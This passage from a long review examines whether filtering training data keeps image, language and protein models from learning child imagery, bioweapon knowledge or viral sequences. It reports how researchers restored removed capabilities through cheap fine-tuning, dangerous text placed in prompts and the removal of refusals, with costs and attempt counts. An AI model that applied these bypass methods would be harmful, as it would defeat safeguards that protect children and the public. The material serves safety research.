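| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image | Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
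| LAION-Face | Both | Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Checking both the image and the caption raises recall because some captions mention a child that the image detector misses. It also combines the false alarms from both checks. The best detector for CC3M used a list of 556 entries and matched them even inside longer words, so it flagged any caption containing "celebration" because the word includes "brat".

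The team used LLaVA-7B with the word list on both datasets because the best detector for LAION-Face would have taken far too long on 34 million images. The numbers of removed images below are calculated from the paper's estimates.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.27 million | 34.3 million |
| Share removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Images of children removed | About 151,000 | About 3.6 million |
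| Other images removed | About 466,000 | About 5.6 million |
| Images of children left | About 9,800 | About 519,000 |
| Children as a share of what is left | 0.6% | 2.1% |

In CC3M the filter removed about three other images for each picture of a child. Its precision was therefore about 25%, down from 35% in the test, probably because the test used only pictures with people in them, while most CC3M images have none. A developer with billions of images would also have to pay for the computing. Creţu and colleagues estimate that checking the English part of LAION-5B one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector, and would still leave millions of pictures of children. Paying for many machines to work in parallel could shorten the time.

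### What the filtered models could still draw

For each dataset, the researchers trained two image generators from scratch, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data, both using the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. They kept the settings, data order and random noise as similar as possible so that differences between the models would come from the filter.

Making abuse images is illegal even for research, so the team used images of a child wearing glasses as a lawful substitute. Like nudity, glasses change how recognisable a person is and may affect whether the person looks like a child. Paid raters rated their confidence that each picture showed a child wearing glasses from −3 to 3. The team counted an attempt as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident.

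| Model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face | Average apparent age, CC3M | Average apparent age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, simple attack | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, more efficient attack | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | Baseline + 1 | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

With the simple attack, filtering lowered raters' confidence by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 on LAION-Face, which is a lot on a scale with a range of six. But an attacker can discard failed pictures. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% and take two minutes at ten seconds each.

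The change in the children's apparent age may matter more than the number of attempts. After adjusting for the style and quality of the pictures, the researchers found that the filtered models drew children who looked 6.5 to 7.9 years older than those drawn by the unfiltered models. The children drawn by the filtered models looked about 15 on average, an age that is hard to tell from young adulthood in a picture. Some of the successful attempts are therefore borderline cases, and IWF's figures suggest that most generated abuse images show younger children.

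An attacker who wants a younger child would need more attempts than the table shows. If only a quarter of the successes on CC3M looked young enough, *r* would fall from 23% to just under 6%, and *Q* would rise from 12 to 51. Those attempts would still take less than ten minutes, so the age shift weakens the attack but doesn't make the filter secure.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection. On LAION-Face, the attacker then needed no more attempts than with the unfiltered model. The generated children still looked 2.6 to 3.3 years older than the unfiltered model's, so the filter still had some effect. The fine-tuning used ordinary pictures, which are legal and easy to find, and took well under an hour of computing.

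Filtering made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted the models to draw a particular child. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from pictures of three child actors that only five people judged, as the team did not want to show likenesses of real children to outside raters. Faked pictures of real children are a growing problem. By October 2026, Report Remove, a British service that works to block explicit images from circulating online, had received more reports that year from children about faked or manipulated images of themselves than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

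### A perfect filter

The filter may have failed only because it missed some children. To test what a perfect filter would achieve, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that the model could not have seen. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained before then.

The model never produced Sprigatito on request, even when the researchers described it in detail. After they fine-tuned the model on a small set of pictures, 87 of 100 outputs showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, by one researcher's count. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped, so they repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled and got 85.

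The comparison is reasonable, even though a cartoon cat is simpler to learn than a child, because the model had already learned what cats look like, just as a model trained without images of children would still learn what adults look like. It suggests that no data filter of this kind, however good, can protect an open-weight image generator from someone willing to fine-tune it.

The experiment is more encouraging for hosted models, because every direct attempt failed when the training data contained no examples. GLIDE's failure to draw people supports this. The two cases suggest that filtering can protect a hosted model if the filter misses very little.

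It is unclear how few pictures of children are enough for a model to learn to generate them. In CC3M, about 9,800 pictures left after filtering were enough for the model to succeed in roughly one attempt in four. The English part of LAION-5B has more than two billion entries. If 7% of them show children, as in CC3M, even a filter with 99.9% recall would leave at least 140,000. That is far more pictures than were left in CC3M but a much smaller share of the data, and the experiments do not separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures help a model learn to generate children. A picture of a distant figure on a beach may contribute nothing, in which case detectors could concentrate on the pictures that do.

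### Mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out images of children also removes whatever else tends to appear in them. The researchers prompted the filtered and unfiltered models with "woman", "mother" and "playground", 50 times each, and had people judge the images.

Filtering children out of LAION-Face made the model worse at generating playgrounds. Every image in that dataset contains a face, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playground images. With CC3M, which has many images without people, the model generated playgrounds as well after filtering as before.

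The filtered models could still generate mothers, sometimes more easily than the unfiltered ones, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures also included a child. But the mothers looked older on both datasets. On LAION-Face, the prompts "mother" and "woman" also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures. The team also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

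A standard measure of image quality, which compares the whole range of a model's pictures with real ones, detected almost none of this damage. The score changed significantly after filtering in only two comparisons. A developer who checked only that score could easily conclude that the filter had done no damage.

The researchers then tried detectors that raised far fewer false alarms, to see whether wrongly removed images were the cause. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked older and women were no longer more stylised. But on CC3M, the new filter made playgrounds harder to generate, which the harsher filter had not done, and made mothers more stylised. Creţu and colleagues conclude that both filters have side effects. They are probably right, since the remaining images are bound to be a skewed sample. But it is odd that the gentler filter was the one that made playgrounds harder to generate,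 and chance differences between training runs may explain some of these results.

Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to reduce the difficulty, because more images of playgrounds would remain after filtering. But if the filter removes images of some kinds of mothers more often than others, the skew would remain however large the dataset is. OpenAI found the same problem with images of women in a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. OpenAI's reweighting might help here too, but Creţu and colleagues did not test it.

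### From glasses to abuse images

The stand-in may make filtering look weaker than it is. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and both children and adults wear them in ordinary photographs. Abuse images involve bodies and poses, which might be much harder for a model to combine with its learned features of children. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their test mostly covers clothed people with visible faces and that they cannot check the real case. A harder combination would have a lower *r* and could require far more attempts, with or without the filter.

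The size of the models may bias the results in the opposite direction. Commercial generators learn from billions of images and combine ideas better than the models in the study. The researchers therefore treat their CC3M results as an upper limit on the difficulty of attacking a larger model, and note that the number of attempts fell from 12 on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face, which is 15 times as large. But LAION-Face also contains only pictures with faces, and the filter had a lower recall on it, 87%. These differences could explain the drop even if size had no effect.

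So the figure of 12 attempts should not be applied to a commercial model. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered models carries over better. Even the best detectors missed enough images of children for a small model to learn from, and a larger model's training set would contain more of them. The fine-tuning result is the most reliable, because it held on both datasets and also for Sprigatito, in a model its developers had trained at full scale.

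The study also tested filtering alone, whereas a company that hosts a generator normally checks requests and outputs as well. Suppose that an unfiltered model succeeds in 80% of attempts and a filtered one in 23%, and that an output check independently blocks 99% of the successful pictures. The attacker then needs 373 attempts without the data filter and 1,301 with it, about three and a half times as many, and each blocked picture gives the company another chance to notice and close the account. A data filter that achieves little alone could therefore be useful alongside other checks. Creţu and colleagues are cautious about this, because offenders are unusually persistent and can open several accounts.

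### Removing adult content instead

A developer can also avoid training on both children and sexual content by removing the sexual content and keeping the children. In 2024, two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, published recommendations that, according to Creţu and colleagues, include removing children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. A developer whose data contains no such content would not need to remove children. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the recommendations.

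Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children rather than sexual content because "a person under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit conduct". People disagree about whether a swimsuit advertisement or a nude painting is explicit, which may help explain the shortcomings of the filters for DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2. Most companies would probably still rather remove pornography than pictures of families. Many do not want their products to generate sexual images anyway, and removing pornography should do little harm to a model's ability to generate ordinary scenes such as playgrounds.

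No comparable study has trained matched models with sexual content removed and measured *Q* for a lawful stand-in, so it is uncertain whether removing sexual content or removing children is better. For a hosted model, removing sexual content seems better, mainly because the model loses less of what users want. The choice matters less for an open-weight model. Adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children are both legal and plentiful, so someone who fine-tunes the model can put back whichever was removed.

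Outsiders cannot easily check how well a company keeps its pledge. A company whose filter catches 94% of the images of children could truthfully say that it had filtered out children and still have trained its model on millions of images of them.

### Auditing a model without making an image

Testers usually learn what an image generator can do by prompting it and looking at the output, but the law prohibits this for abuse images. In July 2026, researchers led by Vinith Suriyakumar, Ashia Wilson and Marzyeh Ghassemi at MIT, working with Thorn, presented a way to test generators without producing any images.

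The method examines adaptors, small add-on files that change how a generator behaves. People who fine-tune a generator often share only the adaptor, because it is much smaller than the full model. The researchers feed random numbers into the model and record how the adaptor changes the values inside it at several points, stopping before the model has formed an image. They average these changes into a summary and compare it with summaries from adaptors whose purpose they already know. WebWire reports that, on variants of three types of model, the method was 100% accurate at identifying adaptors made for generating abuse images.

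A detector that makes no errors on a test set may still make them in use. If the test had included 100 harmless adaptors, for example, no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. Since people publish thousands of new variants every month, that could mean dozens of wrong accusations monthly. A platform could deal with those by having someone review each flagged file before removing it. The researchers say an offender would have to alter an adaptor carefully to escape detection.

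The audit is useful mainly to platforms that host models, which could scan each adaptor when someone uploads it. In Britain, it is already a crime to adapt a model to make abuse images or to distribute such a model, and a scan would help platforms and police find the files. Platforms cannot scan adaptors that offenders make and keep for themselves. The audit also doesn't show whether a data filter worked, because it detects signs that someone has specialised a model, and a newly trained base model has no adaptor to examine.

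The British government has taken a different approach to the legal obstacle, announcing measures that will let designated AI companies and child-safety organisations examine generators, Vigilance Security Magazine reported. If the measures also let these groups prompt the models, they could measure *r* for abuse images directly instead of using a stand-in such as glasses.

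## Deep Ignorance: a language model trained without biothreat text

In the image experiments, a thousand pictures and an hour of computing were enough to teach a filtered generator the concept it lacked. Technical knowledge may be harder to restore, because it consists of thousands of separate facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They removed material related to biological weapons from web text, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge.

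O'Brien and colleagues hypothesized that an attacker who removes a model's refusals gains very little if the model never learned the dangerous material. Their example is a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Their own models had no refusals to remove because the team skipped the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, so the tests directly measured what each model knew.

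### A blocklist, then a classifier

The team first checked the training data, more than 400 million documents, against a blocklist of about 6,000 terms. They built the list by having Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had labelled as related to biothreats. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the dataset without further checks.

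The blocklist also flags harmless pages, such as advice on coughing that mentions pathogens. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, as a classifier to check the flagged pages. Its 198,184 training documents included biothreat papers, general biology papers and ordinary text.

The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105. At that setting, the filter removed a document even if the classifier rated it almost 99% likely to be harmless. In the last stage of pretraining, which uses a smaller and better-chosen dataset, the blocklist alone flagged 9.36% of the documents. The classifier cut the share removed to 4.96%, and a threshold of 0.5 would have cut it to 2.02%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, so more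 than half of what it flagged was harmless.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two filtered models. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, both used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, the "strong" filter again used only the blocklist, while the "weak" filter added the classifier. The team replaced what the weak filter removed with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on a normal amount of science. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, so it is reasonable to attribute large differences between them to the filter.

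### Ruling out good guesses

Deep Ignorance tested its models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to bioweapons, such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless in themselves. One asks which viral vector, a tool of gene therapy, works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Experts wrote them as a proxy, assuming that a model without this background knowledge could not help much with a weapon. Testing a model by asking it to design a weapon would be irresponsible, and a model of this size could not do it anyway.

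Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. But always picking the longest option scores 46% and requires no knowledge of biology. The team had stopped training their unfiltered model soon after it passed 50% on the same test, so this trick does almost as well as a model trained on the biology text. Even a perfect filter could hardly change the score if the model had learned such tricks from other text.

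The team therefore made two stricter versions. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice. Because each answer is scored separately, the model can't compare the options and pick the one that looks most like an exam answer. The researchers removed questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense in this format.

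### What the filtered models knew

The table gives the scores in per cent. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The last column averages MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of common sense.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
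| Strong (blocklist only) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 55.5 |
| Weak (classifier in last stage) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |

On the cloze test, all three filtered models scored at chance. The standard error for 1,076 questions is about 1.3 percentage points, so 24.4% and 26.8% are both consistent with blind guessing. The multiple-choice results are less impressive, because filtering lowered the score only from 43% to between 34% and 35%, still well above chance. The models may have kept some of the knowledge, or they may have found shortcuts that the screening missed. The results support the abstract's claim of "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", though such comparisons are noisy. A seven-point gain on LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, has no obvious connection to removing biothreat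 papers. The replacement documents or chance may explain it, and a loss of a point or two on MMLU may not mean much either.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be among the most durable post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking trains small add-on parts of the network to keep the internal activations for harmless text unchanged and to push those for biothreat text to right angles with the original ones, so that the model can no longer process that text coherently. A second version adds training against deliberate disturbances of the activations. Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the cloze test. Filtering held up better against one of two prompt-only attacks, and circuit breaking held up better against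 the other.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The team fine-tuned the models on biothreat papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The circuit-broken models returned to nearly the unfiltered model's score after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. Filtering therefore held up for more than ten times as many steps as earlier safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred.

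The papers were a severe test because experts had drawn the WMDP questions from the same kind of source. In a much milder test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore disable the safeguard without meaning to.

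An attack of 10,000 steps is still small. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think that collecting good data would be the real obstacle. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, but that includes writing exam questions, which an attacker would not need. The team estimates that a fine-tuning dataset alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That cost would stop many individuals but not a well-funded group. O'Brien and colleagues claim only "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness", and do not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

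The team also tried to make relearning harder by training the model on falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biothreat papers to include errors and added the altered papers to the last stage of training. This barely slowed relearning and often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

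### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that including some toxic text in the training data made a model easier to detoxify. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that those trained on data filtered for harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered data.

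Their explanation is that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. Insulting someone takes no precise information, so a model can pick up the tendency from a few examples or piece it together from ordinary text. The result of a particular virology experiment appears in only a few documents, and a model that has read none of them has nothing from which to piece it together. This would also fit the image results, since a generator that has learned what adults look like already has most of what it needs to draw a child. But this is a conjecture the team formed after seeing the results, and nobody has tested both kinds of content in one experiment.

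### Dangerous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts it never learned if the prompt contains them. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biothreat papers. The filtered models scored near chance when they saw only the question, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt also contained the abstract. A model with a web search tool can often find such text itself.

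Circuit breaking works better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract in the prompt, and the combination did better than either safeguard alone against most other attacks. But no combination the team tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text, because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the model can then use the text in its prompt.

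This limit can be useful for a hosted model, because the developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only when a vetted scientist is using it. The developer of an open-weight model can't control access this way, because the person running the model decides what goes into the prompt.

### Anthropic's pretraining experiment

On 19 August 2025, a week or two after *Deep Ignorance*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Like O'Brien's team, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They do not give the models' sizes.

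Their filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they report the change as a share of what the unfiltered model achieved above chance:

share removed = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%.

By the same measure, O'Brien's weak filter removed 50% on multiple choice and 84% on the cloze test. Anthropic's effect is smaller, and harder to interpret because even the unfiltered model scored low. Always picking the longest option on the biology questions would beat both of Anthropic's scores. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. Anthropic did not test fine-tuning and left it to future work.

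The study is more informative about how to choose a filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones to use as a test set. They tried six kinds of classifier and scored all of them, except a simple search for listed names, with F1, a single number that combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Chen and colleagues compared filters on a test made of synthetic pages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions on what counts as harmful, scored best, at 0.96. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned scored 0.94. They used the small model to scan the whole dataset because the large one was too expensive. They also tried having the large model check what the small one flagged, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no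 filter. A developer who chose a filter by its test score would therefore have chosen the wrong one, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that whole documents are too coarse a unit for filtering. A long news article may contain one sentence of medical detail, and a document filter must either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

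Their filter labels each token, then either masks or removes the unwanted ones. With masking, the model can read these tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a blank marker, so the model never sees it. To label the tokens, the researchers first marked up a sample using features inside an existing language model that respond to medical text. They then used that sample to train a classifier small enough to run on all the data.

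They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology intact. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute *C* predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with compute *C*₀, then

slowdown = *C* / *C*₀.

For the largest models, token removal gave a slowdown of about 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for a document filter. The comparison is probably more reliable than the exact figure of 7,000, which seems to extend beyond the range of unfiltered models the researchers trained. Under the usual rule that compute rises with the square of model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance.

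The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. This was encouraging because one worry is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something and might learn enough from the few that a filter misses.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about something it doesn't understand. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained with a document filter refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. They think the token-removal model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A toxicity classifier cannot rely on that, because toxic sentences are made of common words.

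### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A different approach trains the model on everything but keeps the dangerous knowledge in one place, so that the developer can cut it out afterwards. Shilov and colleagues reserve a few of the network's neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Call the reserved parameters θ_forget and the rest θ_retain. Training then follows three rules:

1. Text labelled as unwanted may change only θ_forget.
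2. For text labelled as harmless, the model runs with θ_forget set to zero, so it learns to manage without those parts.
3. Text with no clear label may change everything.

At the end, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. The third rule gives this scheme its advantage over filtering. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. In this scheme, the reserved parts already specialise in biology and tend to absorb most of the information in the article.

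Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The method removed more biology knowledge than two data filters did at the same loss on other subjects, but training took about 6% more computation. They then measured how much biology text it took to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford ran a similar test with medical text. Both teams compared their methods with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The table gives the amount of fine-tuning text needed to restore the knowledge, as a multiple of the amount needed after RMU.

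| Study | Method | Text needed to restore the knowledge (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Document filter | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | Token masking | 3 |
| Rathi and Radford | Token removal | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Document filters | 6.5 to 7 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved parameters | 7 |

Every method did better than unlearning, but by very different margins. Rathi and Radford's document filter was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning, whereas O'Brien's was more than ten times as durable as circuit breaking. Differences between the settings could explain this. Medicine is a much broader subject than biothreats and turns up in all kinds of documents. Rathi and Radford also balanced precision against recall when they set their threshold, while O'Brien's team accepted poor precision to catch nearly everything. Rathi and Radford found that the advantage over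 unlearning grew with model size, but that larger models, including filtered ones, needed less text to recover as a share of their original training data.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. One experiment used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Because each module can be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and held up about as well as filtering when the researchers fine-tuned the model to recover the knowledge. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM removed more of the knowledge than filtering did.

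A hosted service could use this to include the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it out for everyone else. A developer of open-weight models could delete the modules before release. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and have not yet worked out how to teach such a model to follow instructions. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

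### Half the biology at OpenAI

In 2025 O'Brien remarked that the positive findings were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He most likely meant the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which covers OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not cut the biology data in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

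O'Brien's team removed nearly everything they could find and compared models that differed only in their data, whereas OpenAI removed about half and compared two separate products, which may differ in many other ways. Halving the data should have little effect. If a fact appears in ten documents and a filter catches each with probability *r*, the chance that it removes every copy is *r*¹⁰, which is about 82% for a recall of 98% but only 0.1% for a recall of 50%. If OpenAI only trained the model on the same documents less often, every fact may still have been in the data.

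Wallace and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They add that the result might also mean an attacker would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data.

### Working it out from general science

Even if a filter removed every text on a subject, a model that still understands chemistry and biology might work out the missing knowledge, as the scientists who first discovered it did. Critics raised this objection soon after *Deep Ignorance* appeared. They also pointed out that fragments of the knowledge survive in news stories, fiction and ordinary textbooks. A developer could prevent such reconstruction only by removing much of science or weakening the model's general reasoning, and either would ruin the product. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, lists a version of this problem, which it calls compositional generalization,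 as unsolved.

O'Brien's results don't settle whether a model can work out the filtered material from general science. His filtered models knew as much general science as the unfiltered one and still scored at chance on the cloze test, so they were not reconstructing the answers. But the models were small and had no time to reason before answering. Many WMDP questions are also about what happened in a particular experiment, which nobody can deduce from first principles. Similarly, in the image experiments, Stable Diffusion never drew the unfamiliar Pokémon even from a detailed description. Some of what a weapon-maker needs presumably can't be deduced either, and would have to come from the literature or a laboratory.

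Filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both grow, according to Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues found the same for virology. But Roland and colleagues add that, in absolute terms, larger filtered models still do better on the filtered subject than smaller ones. As a rough calculation, suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and a filter slows its learning of some subject by a factor of 7,000. The model would then know that subject about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations. O'Brien's small unfiltered model, his example of a model with the knowledge, took about 2.3 × 10²² by the standard estimate, so the large filtered model would know roughly as much. The slowdown might be greater at that scale, and predicting text is not the same as helping with a weapon. Still, a filter that looks very strong in relative terms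 could leave a large model with a fair amount of knowledge.

Anthropic's later experience suggests that the problem is real for stronger models. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities in those areas. Broader filters gave mixed results, and Wei thought an effective one would remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. The company preferred classifiers that check requests and outputs. Wei gave no figures, and a co-author of *Deep Ignorance* replied that no one could judge the claim without knowing how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, what tests it had used, and whether it had replaced the removed documents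 with harmless biology.

In 2025, defenders of filtering could argue that language models were too poor at original discovery to reconstruct the missing knowledge. That argument is much weaker for the models of late 2026. A direct test would be to train a large reasoning model on filtered data, then give it problems that require deriving the missing knowledge without web access. No one has published such a test for language models, although *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computing it takes to restore what a filter removed from models of biological sequences. For now, the evidence is much stronger for the danger from text in the prompt than for the danger of reconstruction.

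### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried *Deep Ignorance* had painted "a too rosy picture". He had presented it mainly as a demonstration of what filtering can do. He thought he should have stressed that filtering keeps a model from learning something in pretraining but is not enough to make an open-weight model safe, because an attacker can still fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt.

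O'Brien knew about both weaknesses in 2025, and the paper's abstract mentions the second, but he now thinks they matter more. Deep Ignorance argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, since anyone who can find a document can read it without the model. O'Brien now thinks he was generalising from the chatbots of that summer. He knows how to program, yet he gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right papers could gain a lot from an agent that reads them, plans the work and corrects mistakes.

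O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable. He thinks a lasting solution would keep an open-weight model from learning the dangerous material later or reasoning about it when it appears in the prompt, and nobody yet knows how to do that. He wants open-weight developers to invest in that research immediately and worries that some companies treat filtering as if it were already the solution. Another commenter replied that few such companies had said or published anything about filtering.

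## Protein models trained without viral sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings, much as a text model learns from sentences. During training, some letters in each string are hidden and the model predicts them. To do this well, it must learn patterns left by evolution, such as which amino acids can replace one another without breaking the protein. Researchers use the trained model to predict how a protein folds or which mutations will damage it. Such models can also generate new proteins and improve existing ones, according to Wang, Huot and colleagues in *Without Safeguard, AI-Bio Integration Risks Accelerating Future Pandemics*.

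Useful predictions about viruses are often dangerous too. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes a model trained only on sequences collected before 2020. The model predicted 66% of the mutations that later became common in the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells. A vaccine maker could use such predictions to prepare for the next variant, but someone else could use them to make a virus more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* singles out tools that predict a virus's transmissibility or drug resistance as dual-use.

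Developers usually release these models with open weights, so they cannot rely on a deployment filter. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) write in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that leaving viruses out of the training data has become the default safeguard for DNA models.

### Evo 2

The best-known example is Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it without sequences from any virus known to infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as fungi, plants and animals. They kept sequences from viruses that infect bacteria. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the developers, told The New York Times (2026).

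Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the exclusion worked as intended. Evo 2's scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and its output was essentially random when the team tried to make it complete a human-virus protein. They also warn that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

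Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that less than an hour of computing on one graphics processor restored much of what excluding viral sequences had removed from the model. They also report that some of the knowledge had been in the model all along, though its predictions about viruses are still too weak to be easily misused.

These tests could not show how much excluding the viruses had reduced Evo 2's capabilities, because no version of the model has been trained with them included.

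### Four filters and three tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, provided that comparison for proteins in October 2026. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can release a model's weights. Aaron Maiwald, Roderick McNeill and colleagues at the institute and elsewhere tested that reasoning in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

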